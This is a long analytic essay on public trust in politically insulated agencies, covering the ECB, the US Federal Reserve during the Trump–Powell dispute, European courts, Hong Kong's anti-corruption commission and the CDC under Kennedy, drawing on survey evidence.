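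On the second reading, this finding is the best evidence that insulation lowers trust, because it links distrust to the bank's autonomy and not just to its results. But it doesn't show whether people distrusted the bank before they came to see it as too autonomous. As with the stakeholders in EU food safety, people may conclude that the bank is too autonomous because they dislike its decisions. On the first reading, the finding is nearly true by definition, since distrusting an agency mostly means doubting that it will do its job.

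The study also can't explain why trust fell, because it measured opinion only once, before the crisis, and can show only who distrusted the bank then. Resentment could explain the fall only if more people noticed the bank's autonomy or began to mind it, which is plausible. *The Complex Relationship between Independence and Accountability* (Heldt and Mueller, 2018) links mass criticism of the bank to its interference in countries' domestic affairs and its new powers over commercial banks. The crisis also put the bank on the evening news, so people who had barely heard of it could begin to resent its autonomy.

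A survey experiment by Angino and Secola, reported by Ehrmann, gives a little more support. People expressed more trust in the ECB when asked early in a questionnaire than when asked later, after they had had a chance to learn and think about what the bank does. The difference came mostly from those who felt they knew little about it. If simply thinking about the bank lowers trust, greater attention during the crisis might have lowered it too. However, many other studies find that people who know more about central banking trust central banks more, and the questionnaire may just have made people feel ignorant.

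Some evidence points the other way. When the ECB asked members of the public what they wanted from it, they often urged it to take on wider social and economic problems. People who resent an unelected body's power don't usually ask it to use more. The participants were not typical of the public, but their requests are a reminder that many complaints about the bank concern what it does rather than its right to decide. Germans also came to trust the Bundesbank partly because it stood up to governments. In 1974 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned party colleagues, in a confidential report that later leaked, that the public would not take their side in an open conflict with the Bundesbank.

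### The Commission and national governments

Comparing the ECB with other institutions should help separate the effect of a bad economy from anything specific to the bank. Roth and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2012 trust in the ECB fell more than trust in the European Commission or the European Parliament in eleven of the twelve countries. In Greece, trust in the Commission fell most, followed by trust in the ECB. If people had simply turned against the EU, the three falls should have been about equal.

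Germany, the Netherlands and Finland had the largest extra fall, with net trust in the ECB dropping 29 to 38 points more than net trust in the Commission. In Germany, net trust fell 48 points for the ECB and about 10 for the Commission, so almost four-fifths of the ECB's fall was specific to the bank.

These three countries were creditors, had no troika programme and lost few jobs. The most likely cause of the lost trust is the bank's help for indebted governments. Many German critics complained that the ECB was not independent enough. They thought it had given in to those governments by financing them, which its founding treaty forbids. Jürgen Stark, the German on its executive board, resigned over the bond purchases in 2011. If ordinary Germans agreed with the critics, they stopped trusting the bank because it looked less insulated, even though the law protecting it had not changed. This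 is a guess, because the surveys had no question about it, but it fits the Danish pay experiment, in which people judged a commission's independence by what it decided.

National governments are a better comparison than the Commission, which voters don't elect either. In Eurobarometer surveys across the EU, trust in national governments fell from about a third of people in 2008 to a little over a quarter in 2012. That drop is much smaller than the ECB's in percentage points, but governments started far lower and had less trust to lose. Roth and colleagues note that rising unemployment in the four debtor countries damaged trust in national institutions too. Voters there could remove their leaders, and several governments did lose power in 2011 and 2012, so trust can collapse even in institutions that answer to voters.

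People in the EU still trust their elected governments less than they trust the ECB. In spring 2026, *Standard Eurobarometer 105* found that 37% trusted their national government, compared with 51% for the Commission and 54% for the ECB. In France, 44% trusted the ECB and 21% trusted the government. Even in Greece, where the ECB has done worst, 26% trusted it and only 21% trusted the government. Since Greeks trust their elected government even less than the ECB, their distrust of the bank looks less like a judgement on unelected officials.

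Unlike an insulated agency, a government can get a fresh start from an election. Trust in the Dutch government rose from 24% to 49% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, after a general election in October, while Dutch trust in the ECB rose by 4 points. Trust in the Czech government rose by 16 points, also after an election. The lack of such a fresh start may be why trust in the ECB took so long to recover. Ehrmann cites evidence from Istrefi and Piloiu that after an economic shock, trust in central banks recovers more slowly than growth.

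### Support for the euro

Europeans kept supporting the euro while they lost trust in the ECB. Roth and colleagues note that most people in the twelve countries still wanted the currency during the crisis. Dreher, Jütting and Schölermann (2025) report in *Hitting record highs* that support in the euro area reached a record 83% in 2025. In spring 2026, support was 82% but only 53% trusted the ECB, so more than a quarter of people in the euro area must have supported the currency without saying they trusted its central bank.

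Political scientists often distinguish support for a system from satisfaction with the people running it. By this logic, the distrust of 2012 was mostly a judgement on how the bank was handling the crisis, not a rejection of monetary union. The evidence on unemployment fits this interpretation better than it fits deep resentment of monetary union itself.

But a person could support the euro and still want elected finance ministers to control its interest rates. Some people may also support the currency because leaving it would be costly. A Greek with savings in euros had good reason to fear having them converted into a weaker drachma, whatever she thought of the ECB. So the figures show that distrust didn't spread to the currency, but they don't show whether people still wanted the ECB to be independent of politicians.

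The combination may have protected the bank. Roth and colleagues warned in 2014 that distrust would endanger the ECB's independence because citizens would press politicians to reduce it. Ehrmann cites earlier work with Fratzscher, which found that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it was low. Politicians complained loudly during the crisis, but the bank kept its legal protection, and in 2014, with trust still near its lowest, it gained the power to supervise the euro area's largest banks. When changing the law requires every member state to agree, an agency can keep its independence for years without much public trust, at least as long as people want the system it belongs to.

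### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

If poor results caused the fall in trust after 2008, a later failure should have caused another. Inflation surged after the pandemic, reaching 10.6% in the euro area in October 2022, more than five times the ECB's 2% target, and the bank's forecasts had been far too low. Because price stability is the ECB's main legal duty, this was a clearer failure at its job than anything in the euro crisis.

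The results differ by survey. Ehrmann finds that trust in the ECB does not seem to have changed much in Eurobarometer, but it fell in the bank's own monthly survey of consumers. A survey of Dutch consumers by van der Cruijsen, van Rooij and de Haan found a substantial drop in trust in both the ECB and the Dutch central bank. Most respondents thought the government was responsible for keeping prices stable, and trust in politics fell too.

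The Bank of England did worse. The share of people satisfied with its work minus the share dissatisfied fell from between 20 and 30 points before the surge to −20 in the third quarter of 2023. But its survey measures satisfaction with how well the bank sets interest rates to control inflation, which is a much harsher test when inflation is 10%. Eurobarometer measures general trust, right after questions about other EU institutions, so it probably understates the anger at the ECB.

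Even so, Eurobarometer asked the same question in both crises and found that trust fell enormously in the first and very little in the second. The obvious difference is unemployment, which soared in southern Europe after 2008 but stayed low across the euro area while prices were rising. Many people could also blame Russia's invasion of Ukraine for their heating bills, and the bank didn't have to choose so openly between debtor and creditor countries. Guillochon and ter Ellen, cited by Ehrmann, found that inflation began to affect trust in the ECB only once it was high enough to worry people, so prices matter, but apparently less than jobs.

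The public reacted most strongly to the crisis that did the most damage, even though the European Central Bank missed its target more clearly in another. This partly supports the view that trust in an insulated agency depends on its performance. Legislators who give an agency a narrow goal may find that people judge it on other outcomes too.

### How much of the fall came from insulation

Insulation alone can't explain why trust fell, since the bank was just as insulated in 2008, when more than half of people trusted it, and is just as insulated today, when 80% of people in Portugal trust it. Insulation might still have made the fall larger once something else had started it.

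Comparing the bank with the Commission gives a rough upper limit on insulation's direct effect in some countries. In Germany, trust in the bank fell by 48 points. About 10 of those match the fall in trust in the Commission, and the other 38 reflect everything that set the bank apart from it, including the bond purchases, its association with failing commercial banks and its stronger legal protection. Insulation could account for all 38 points only if the other differences had no effect, which is very unlikely given Germans' obvious grievance about the bonds. In Spain, unemployment by itself would predict most of the fall, and other institutions lost trust as well. Insulation's direct share is therefore probably small in both countries. However, the Commission is also fairly insulated, so this comparison could miss some resentment that people feel towards both bodies.

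Insulation probably had a larger indirect effect on trust, through what it allowed the bank to do. Roth and colleagues argue that independence let the ECB support government bonds against strong opposition, and that this helped to stabilise the euro area. A bank that took orders from national governments might have been unable to agree on the purchases. It would have avoided a quarrel with German savers, but the crisis would have lasted longer, more people in Spain and Italy would have lost their jobs, and trust in the bank would have fallen further there. On this view, insulation reduced trust in some countries and limited its fall in others, but we cannot tell which effect was larger because we cannot observe the euro area without an insulated bank.

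## Surveys of party loyalty and support for independence

Europeans who distrusted the ECB in 2012 may still have preferred it to their finance ministers, but the Eurobarometer survey didn't include that question. American surveys come closer to an answer, because researchers have asked about trust in the Federal Reserve, its independence, and who would gain power if it lost that independence. The answers often depend on which party holds the presidency. People who say they support an independent agency may therefore want to keep all politicians out of its decisions, or only those from the other party.

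US law strongly protects the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), from politicians. The president nominates the seven members of its board of governors and the Senate confirms them, but a full term lasts 14 years, the Fed funds itself, and presidents cannot easily dismiss a governor. The chair serves four-year terms. If legal protection were enough to keep party politics out of people's opinions of the Fed, Republicans and Democrats should trust it about equally, whoever is president.

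### Trust and the president's party

*Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) uses Gallup polls that asked about 1,000 Americans each April how much confidence they had in the Fed's chair on the economy. In every year from 2001 to 2023, confidence was highest among people who belonged to the president's party or leaned towards it. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of people with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence was in each party than among independents, after adjusting for age, sex, education and income.

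| Period | President's party | Other party | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | +22.7 | +7.2 | 15.5 |
| 2009–2019 | +23.5 | +3.9 | 19.6 |
| 2020–2023 | +25.6 | −5.7 | 31.3 |

The chair's own politics can't explain why the party that trusts the Fed more changes with the president. Ben Bernanke chaired the Fed under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Jerome Powell under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In both cases, the more trusting party changed when the president did, even though the chair stayed the same.

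Gallup's question may exaggerate the effect, because it asks about the chair along with the president, the Treasury secretary and the leaders of Congress, which encourages people to think of them as one team. Gallup's *Americans Lack Confidence in Major Economic Leaders* (2023) reports confidence of between 34% and 38% in each of them, including Powell. But a University of Michigan survey that asks about the Federal Reserve System itself shows the same tendency. People in the president's party were 15 points less likely than independents to say they had lost confidence in the Fed over the previous five years, while supporters of the other party were about as likely as independents to say so.

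The gap between the parties in confidence in the Fed doubled over the two decades, mostly because the opposition became less confident. Biden was president for most of the last period, when inflation reached 9%, so Republicans may have been reacting to inflation as well as party loyalty.

Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did after Trump won the 2024 election, though they should have trusted it more if trust simply followed the presidency. Binder and colleagues surveyed 3,145 people online, about half of them five days before the inauguration in January 2025 and the rest five days after it. They asked how much people trusted the Fed to stabilise inflation, from 0 to 10. Before the inauguration, trust averaged 4.7 among Democrats, 4.1 among Republicans and 3.3 among independents. Afterwards, the averages were slightly higher in all three groups, at 5.0, 4.3 and 3.9 respectively.

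High inflation may have done lasting damage to the Fed's reputation among Republicans, or the pandemic may have made them warier of experts in general. The survey also came very early in Trump's term, when people still seemed to regard the economy as Biden's. Its question was narrower than Gallup's, which could account for part of the break. Trump's criticism of the Fed is another possible cause, but Binder and colleagues found no sign in the Gallup or Michigan data that Republicans lost confidence because of his Twitter attacks on Powell, which began in 2019.

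Republicans' lower trust did not make them expect higher inflation. In January 2025 they expected prices to fall by 0.4% over the next year, while Democrats expected a rise of 6.0%. In the Michigan surveys from 2017 to 2021, people in the president's party expected inflation to be 2.3 percentage points lower than the opposition did, and accounting for confidence in the Fed narrowed that gap only to 2.1 points. Many Americans apparently base their forecasts on the president rather than the Fed, which fits poorly with the theory of credible commitment.

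### Whose side people think the Fed is on

Members of the same party can disagree about whether the Fed favours one side, so party membership is only a rough guide to how people see it. Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, asked 5,532 Americans on the day of Trump's inauguration whether the Fed favoured either party. They counted independents with the party they felt closer to, and found that 57% saw the Fed as neutral, 31% thought it favoured the other party, and 12% thought it favoured their own.

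People who thought the Fed favoured the other party had much less trust in its ability to manage inflation and unemployment than people who saw it as neutral. The gap was nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. If we picked two otherwise similar people, one from each group, the one who saw the Fed as neutral would be more trusting about 73% of the time. People who thought the Fed favoured their own party trusted it more than those who saw it as neutral, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

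An agency that looks partisan therefore seems to lose more trust on one side than it gains on the other. If everyone saw the Fed as partisan and half of them thought it was on their side, average trust would be about 0.3 standard deviations lower, by these estimates, than if everyone saw it as neutral. This assumes that seeing the Fed as partisan causes distrust, but distrust could also make people see it as partisan.

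Kuang and colleagues also asked how far people agreed with five statements about the Fed's independence, such as that it sets interest rates without needing officials' approval. People who thought the Fed favoured the other party gave it lower scores on all five. Democrats who thought it favoured their own party mostly rated it as more independent than Democrats who saw it as neutral did. Republicans who thought it favoured their party rated it as less free to set interest rates and control its own budget. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these Republicans expected the Fed to move closer to Trump's policies and may have welcomed this. If so, they valued the Fed for being on their side and cared little about its independence.

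### Telling people about 14-year terms

Kuang and colleagues then tested whether information could change these perceptions. One randomly chosen group read that Fed governors serve 14-year terms, which span several presidencies and help insulate them from short-term political pressure. This group also read that the president nominates the governors and that the committee setting interest rates includes both Republicans and Democrats. A second group read that the Fed's goals, high employment and stable prices, are nonpartisan and benefit everyone. About 70% of participants answered more questions a week later, when most had probably forgotten the exact wording. The percentages below are calculated from the statistical estimates.

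| One week later | No message | 14-year terms | Nonpartisan goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the Fed as neutral | 54% | 60% | 59% |
| Trust more than before that it cares about all Americans | 42% | 47% | 47% |
| Trust its ability more than before | 28% | 30% (unclear) | 29% (unclear) |
| Rate it as more independent than before | 48% | 50% (unclear) | 54% |

"Unclear" means that the difference from the group given no message could be due to chance. High figures in that group are normal, since many people answer slightly differently when asked twice.

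The message about terms raised the share of people who called the Fed neutral by about six percentage points. It also slightly raised trust in the Fed's intentions but had no clear effect on trust in its competence. Surprisingly, a message about the Fed's legal protection from politicians didn't clearly raise perceived independence, while a message about its goals did.

The reason may be that the message also reminded people that the president chooses the governors. Binder and colleagues gave some participants a similar account of how presidents nominate governors and the Senate confirms them. It left out the 14-year terms and added that Trump had appointed Powell and Biden had reappointed him. This account lowered perceived independence, mainly among Democrats, and had no effect on trust, although the researchers had expected the evidence of support from both parties to reassure people.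 In another group, reading that recent Senate votes on nominees had become more partisan lowered both trust and perceived independence. So an agency that explains its legal protections may also draw attention to the politicians who appoint its leaders.

### Who would gain the power

Support for independence is harder to measure than trust, because people may not have considered the alternative. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans in August 2024, shortly after Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the likely Democratic candidate. Participants read how the Fed sets interest rates and how the law protects it, then said whether its independence should decrease or increase. Nearly half wanted no change, about 30% wanted less independence and under 20% wanted more. Republicans and Democrats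 hardly differed. People who trusted the Fed were only slightly more likely to support its independence.

Some participants then read that a less independent Fed would probably give the president more power, perhaps including the power to overturn the Fed's decisions, remove its officials or, in extreme cases, set interest rates. When everyone answered the question again, support for independence was 0.24 standard deviations higher in this group than among people who had not read this. Across all the groups that learned about the president, the effect was 0.41 standard deviations among those who could later recall the information. Some people who wanted to weaken the Fed had apparently not considered who would gain power.

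DiGiuseppe and colleagues also told some participants that polls favoured Trump and others that polls favoured Harris. Among people who identified with a party, learning that the president would gain power raised support for independence by 0.44 standard deviations when they read that the other party was likely to win, but by only 0.15 standard deviations when they read that their own party was. On these figures, about a third of the effect remains when a person's own party is likely to gain the power, and the rest depends on party.

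That split is only approximate. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the news about the polls did little to change expectations, because 80% of partisans already thought their own candidate would win. A more convincing message might have shown a larger effect of party. But support for independence still rose when people learned that the president would gain power, even though most partisans expected that president to be from their own side, which counts against a purely partisan explanation.

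After Trump won, DiGiuseppe and colleagues contacted 1,022 of the same people again. Democrats now supported the Fed's independence more than in August, and Republicans supported it less. Many Republicans who had wanted to leave the Fed alone now wanted to reduce its independence. Other events during those three months could have contributed, but few would push the two parties in opposite directions. Economic self-interest probably doesn't explain the shift, because Republicans and Democrats had given similar answers about whether high or low interest rates would be better for them personally.

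People who support the Fed's independence even when their own party is about to win may want protection from the other party's future presidents, rather than valuing independence in itself. A Republican in 2024 could think that Trump would set interest rates well and still worry about what the next Democratic president would do with the same power. Political scientists use this idea of insurance to explain why politicians accept independent courts, and it could apply to voters too. Researchers could test it by telling people that a president of their own party would control interest rates for a single term, after which the Fed would definitely get its independence back. People who still objected would have some reason other than fear of their opponents.

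### Packing the courts in nine European countries

In *Citizens' Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend tested whether Europeans would let a government they liked weaken their country's highest court. They asked 11,352 people in nine countries to choose one reform from each of six imaginary pairs. Each reform's content, its sponsor and the reaction of the court's judges were chosen at random. Three of the four possible reforms reduced the court's independence: the government would appoint half of the judges, parliament would vote every three years on whether each judge could stay, or a three-quarters majority in parliament could override the court. The fourth gave the court more administrative staff.

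Respondents liked the extra staff most and government appointment of half the judges least. They were only about 3 percentage points less likely to choose a reform if it made judges seek parliament's approval every three years, and about 7 points less likely if it let parliament override rulings. Judges who need parliament's approval have an obvious reason to avoid upsetting it, but respondents may not have noticed this, or they may have thought it fair for elected representatives to have a say. A government that wants to control a court could therefore meet less resistance by acting through parliament.

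The government's own supporters provide the hardest test. Engst and Gschwend defined them as the third of people in each country who felt ideologically closest to the government. On average, even they were less likely to choose a reform that let the government appoint half the judges than one that provided more staff. They were also less likely to choose a reform when the judges warned that it would definitely threaten the court's independence. This is better evidence than the American surveys that people value independence in itself, because these supporters tended to turn down extra power for a government they liked. However, some of them may have been thinking of a future government, and preferring something as harmless as more court staff doesn't take much commitment to independence.

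Engst and Gschwend find that government supporters resisted court-packing less in more polarised countries. They measure polarisation by how much people differed in how far they felt the government was from their own views. Supporters in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden generally resisted court-packing more than those in Hungary and Poland. The study covers nine countries, so Hungary and Poland have a lot of influence on the result. Governing parties there had already taken considerable control of the courts, so their supporters may have seen little independence left to defend. The judges' warnings also had more effect in countries where people trusted the court more, so a court that has lost public trust may struggle to rally people against an attack.

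### An anti-corruption agency in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, distrust of the government seems to have made people more willing to let an agency act freely. The colonial government founded the Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974, after a scandal, when few people trusted the police to investigate corruption. The commission's formal independence is limited because the commissioner answers directly to the head of the city's government, and the government's justice secretary decides whom to prosecute.

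The commission surveyed about 1,500 randomly chosen residents each year from 1992 to 2019. Between 1994 and 2009 it also asked whether its powers were too large and whether it needed more outside supervision. Among people who thought the government was fairly clean, those who considered the commission effective were more likely to want limits on it, perhaps because an effective investigator has more power to abuse and is less needed when the government is clean. People who thought corruption was common in government departments were much less likely to want limits on a commission they considered effective. This difference appeared only after Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997, when people had new reasons to worry about who controlled the government.

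People's willingness to report corruption to the commission followed a similar pattern. Among people who thought the government was corrupt, rating the commission's effectiveness one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a 6.5 percentage point higher chance of being willing to report, compared with 2.7 percentage points among others. In 2019, a year of mass protests, approval of the government fell to a record low, while the share of people willing to report corruption to the commission rose to a record high of 81%. In a separate 2020 survey, 40% of people who trusted the commission did not trust the government.

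Hong Kong residents' view of the commission is very different from Europeans' view of the ECB, which most rate the same as other EU institutions. The commission had investigated the government itself, and its cases led to charges against a former head of the city's government and a former chief secretary, so people could see that it was separate from the government without knowing the law. However, the commission ran the annual surveys, and some people may have hesitated to criticise it to its own interviewers. The surveys also end before China imposed a national security law on the city in 2020. Residents' support for independence depended on whether they trusted the government. Those who distrusted it wanted an effective agency free of supervision, while many of those who trusted it preferred more control.

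### The Fed after the attacks on Powell

Trump spent a year pressing Powell for lower interest rates, and by January 2026 the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into Powell. Yet Newser's *The Public Figure With Highest Approval May Be a Surprise* (2025) reports that Powell had the highest approval, at 44%, of the 13 political, economic and judicial leaders Gallup asked about in December 2025. A year of attacks had not turned the public against him, though the poll does not show that he had become more popular since 2023, when Gallup asked about confidence rather than approval.

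In a January 2026 poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whom they would trust more to set interest rates if they had to choose, and whether they approved of the investigation. MAGA supporters are people who identify with Trump's political movement.

| Group | Trust Powell more | Trust Trump more | Approve of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 44% | 18% | 32% |
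| Democrats | 76% | 1% | 14% |
| Republicans | 17% | 40% | 57% |
| MAGA Republicans | 7% | 55% | 68% |
| Other Republicans | 37% | 20% | 42% |

Republicans preferred Trump to Powell, even though Trump had first appointed Powell as chair. So the break that Binder and colleagues found in January 2025 was probably not a brief delay while Republicans adjusted to winning. Supporting the president may raise people's trust in an independent agency only as long as the president doesn't treat its leader as an opponent. The 2019 tweets are evidence against this, but people are much more likely to notice a criminal investigation than tweets.

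Republicans outside the MAGA movement preferred Powell to Trump by 37% to 20%. They may have believed that no president should set interest rates, or they may only have doubted Trump. Democrats overwhelmingly preferred Powell, but that is also weak evidence of support for independence, because the question compared two people rather than two sets of rules.

Opinions about interest rates had also become partisan. YouGov found that 65% of Republicans wanted the Fed to lower rates, compared with 35% of Democrats. In 2024, DiGiuseppe and colleagues had found that Republicans and Democrats barely differed on which rates they thought would benefit them. The questions differed, but many Republicans may have adopted the president's position. People who wanted lower rates split between Trump and Powell (30% to 27%), while those who wanted rates to rise or stay the same chose Powell by 73% to 8%.

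The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to replace Powell as chair, on May 13, 2026 (Venema, *Kevin Warsh Fed Chair Nomination*, 2026). Powell said in April that he would stay on the board as a governor until 2028 (PBS News Hour, *Powell says he will stay on Fed board after chair term ends*, 2026). His long term as a governor thus let him keep a vote on interest rates after his term as chair ended, even though the president had attacked him.

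The change of chair also makes it harder for Trump to shift blame. *Trump and Warsh's fates are now tied, for better or worse* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, notes that Trump could blame Powell for everything from mortgage rates to slow growth. Voters may find blaming the Fed chair less convincing now that Trump's own choice holds the job.

The polls on Powell predate Warsh's appointment, so they can't show whether it restored the old pattern. If it did, Republicans should now trust the Fed more than Democrats do. The parties also differ widely over the Supreme Court, whose members serve for life. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 52% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Court, compared with 12% of Democrats. Republican presidents had appointed six of its nine justices. Life terms may free the justices from the presidents who chose them, but they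 also keep one party's appointees in office long after that party loses an election, which gives the other party a lasting reason to distrust the Court.

### Why trust can hold steady during a dispute

An attack on an agency's independence can lower trust in it only if people hear about the attack and think it changes what the agency will do. Binder and colleagues told some participants that Trump might try to replace Powell, and told others both this and that Powell had said he would refuse to resign if asked. Neither message had a noticeable effect on trust in the Fed or on its perceived independence. Some participants may already have known this, but many Americans seem not to connect the Fed with the things they care about. The survey asked participants several questions about the Fed before asking them to explain why they expected the election to change inflation. Only 3% of those who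 expected inflation to rise and 5% of those who expected it to fall mentioned interest rates, Powell or anything else about monetary policy.

In YouGov's poll, about 30% of Americans neither supported nor opposed the criminal investigation of the Fed chair. About the same share did not say what the Fed should do with interest rates. People who don't follow the dispute have no reason to change their minds about the Fed, so their answers keep the average steady.

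Opposing reactions among people who follow a political dispute over an agency may cancel out in the average. Suppose 40% of people support each party and the other 20% ignore the dispute. If an attack on the agency makes one party's supporters ten points less likely to trust it and the other's ten points more likely, overall trust doesn't change, even though opinion has shifted among both parties' supporters. The agency would still be in a weaker position, because its support would depend on who wins the next election.

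A long and bitter dispute can make people pay attention. Engst and Gschwend asked people to name the head of their country's highest court. Only 21% could in the Netherlands, where people trust the court, compared with 70% in Poland, where the government had been fighting over the courts for years. Much of people's trust in an agency may therefore come from having had no reason to think about it.

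Most people will notice political control of a central bank mainly through its effects, which take time to appear. If a president's appointees cut interest rates too far, borrowers would benefit first, and it could be a year or more before prices rose enough for people to blame the bank. A poll taken before then might even show a rise in trust.

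## Surveys before and after politicians took more control

The Fed kept its legal protections throughout Trump's dispute with Powell, so polls about it can't show what happens to trust when politicians take charge of an agency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which advises Americans on vaccines and disease outbreaks, is a better case. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration replaced its leaders and vaccine advisers and shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for all children. Several pollsters asked about the agency before and after most of these changes, and all found that trust or approval fell. They disagree about how far it fell, and party loyalty explains some of the drop.

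### How political control of the CDC grew

The CDC never had formal independence. No single law defines its mission and structure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, and the health department has shaped it through reorganisations. Congress wrote the director's job into law only in 2022. Under the statute, published on govinfo, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent.

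In practice, though, experts had a lot of influence over vaccine policy. A committee of outside advisers reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, which the CDC usually adopted. So the case involves a loss of actual independence, and also of perceived independence if the public noticed.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In May he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccination for pregnant women and healthy children, as Medical Economics (2026) reports. On June 9 he removed all 17 members of the advisory committee, and he later appointed others. The new committee voted for several changes, which the CDC adopted. In January 2026 the administration changed the entire childhood schedule without consulting even the new committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations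 in 2025 and 2026*. The number of diseases for which the CDC recommended routine vaccination fell from 17 to 11.

A federal court suspended these changes on March 16, 2026. The government appealed, and in May the president issued an executive order telling the CDC to reexamine the schedule (Congressional Research Service, *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*). The CDC also had no Senate-confirmed director for nearly a year, until the Senate confirmed Dr. Erica Schwartz in August (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director*, 2026).

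### A fall of 27 points in a year

The largest fall appears in two polls by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity. The pollsters asked people how much they trusted the CDC's recommendations for improving health. *A View from 100 Days* (2025) covered 3,343 adults in March 2025, before Kennedy removed the advisers. *One Year In* (2026) covered 2,205 adults a year later, just after the court's ruling. The table shows the share who trusted the recommendations a great deal or somewhat.

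| Group | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | −58 |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | −30 |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | +4 |
| All adults | 77% | 50% | −27 |

The Republicans' gain in trust offset little of the Democrats' loss. If the three groups were the same size, average trust would be (92 + 77 + 63) ÷ 3, or 77.3%, in 2025 and (34 + 47 + 67) ÷ 3, or 49.3%, in 2026. The Democrats' loss lowers the average by 19.3 points and the independents' loss lowers it by another 10, while the Republicans' gain raises it by only 1.3. The sample actually contained far fewer independents than Democrats or Republicans, but weighting the groups by their actual sizes gives nearly the same averages.

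Even if every Republican had come to trust the CDC, the average of the three groups would have been only 60.3%, too low to make up for these losses. When an agency starts with broad trust, a politician who takes it over has much more trust to lose than to gain. But that doesn't explain why Republicans gained so little, since 37% of them did not trust the CDC in 2025 and most of those could have changed their minds. Their four-point rise could be due to chance, and the share of Republicans with a great deal of trust fell from 19% to 17%.

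Trust in the CDC had been steady before 2025. Harvard's earlier polls found that 74% to 78% of Americans trusted it from 2022 to 2023, even though any president could have brought it under tighter control. High trust evidently doesn't require formal independence. But the CDC had little legal means to resist once a government decided to use its powers over the agency.

The order of the questions probably exaggerates the fall. In 2025 the pollsters asked about trust near the start of the interview, before they mentioned the new leaders. In 2026 they first asked people how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office, then whether having new people in charge under Trump had changed their trust in federal health agencies, and then how much they trusted the CDC now. Someone who had just said that Trump's appointees made them trust those agencies less would find it awkward to then express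 much trust in one of them.

March 2025 is also an imperfect baseline, because Trump and Kennedy were already in office. In the 2026 poll, 52% of Republicans recalled trusting the CDC before Trump's term, whereas 63% had said in March 2025 that they trusted it. Some Republicans may have begun to trust the agency more as soon as Trump returned, in which case the comparison with March 2025 misses part of their gain. Or they may have trusted it more under Biden than they later recalled. Even if their memories were accurate, the Republican gain would be 15 points, still far less than the Democratic loss.

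### Smaller falls in other polls

KFF, a health policy research organisation, asks more narrowly how much people trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. KFF's *Poll* (2026) reports that 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount in January 2026, down more than ten points since the start of Trump's second term. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* gives KFF's earlier figures by party.

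Two more series use different questions. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* describes an Axios/Ipsos poll that asked about trust in the federal government's recommendations on childhood vaccines. Gallup asks people to rate the job the CDC is doing, and *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports those ratings up to September 2026.

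| Poll and question | Period | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and de Beaumont: trust CDC health recommendations | March 2025 to March 2026 | 77% to 50% | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| KFF: trust CDC for vaccine information | April 2025 to January 2026 | over 57% to 47% | about 70% to 55% | 51% to 43% |
| Axios/Ipsos: trust federal childhood vaccine advice | June 2025 to March 2026 | 71% to 60% | 81% to 66% | 69% to 63% |
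| Gallup: CDC doing an excellent or good job | 2024 to September 2026 | 40% to 26% | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |

(KFF's figure of over 57% refers to the start of Trump's term.)

All four polls show a large fall among Democrats, but the results for Republicans are mixed. Republican opinion improved where the question was about the agency in general and worsened where it was about vaccines. Many Republicans may have liked the agency's new direction while becoming less sure what to believe about vaccines. However, the changes among Republicans in the KFF and Ipsos polls are close to what chance alone could produce.

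KFF's longer series helps separate the effect of the change of president from that of later events. Among Democrats, trust fell from 88% in September 2023 to about 70% in April 2025, 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. More than half of the 33-point fall happened before Kennedy dismissed the advisers or changed the childhood schedule. Republican trust rose by about ten points between September 2023 and April 2025. Some Democrats were probably reacting to Trump's return or Kennedy's appointment, just as trust in the Fed tends to shift with the president's party.

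After April 2025, trust fell by about 15 points among Democrats. It also fell by about eight points among Republicans, whose trust had previously risen. Party loyalty can't easily explain a fall in the president's own party, so this later period is better evidence that political control, or the decisions it led to, reduced trust. These declines also suggest a smaller effect than the 27 points in the Harvard poll.

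### What else could have lowered trust

The policy itself may also have lowered trust. A parent who thinks babies need the hepatitis B vaccine has good reason to trust the CDC less once it stops recommending the vaccine for all babies, whoever made the decision. Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard at least something about it, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. People are not very good at explaining their own opinions, but the answers suggest that the change didn't raise many people's trust.

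In the Harvard poll, independents split almost evenly on whether to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines, with 48% in favour and 52% against, yet their trust in the CDC fell by 30 points. Seven in ten said that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, and six in ten said agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. Some independents who were content to recommend fewer vaccines may therefore have disliked how the government went about it.

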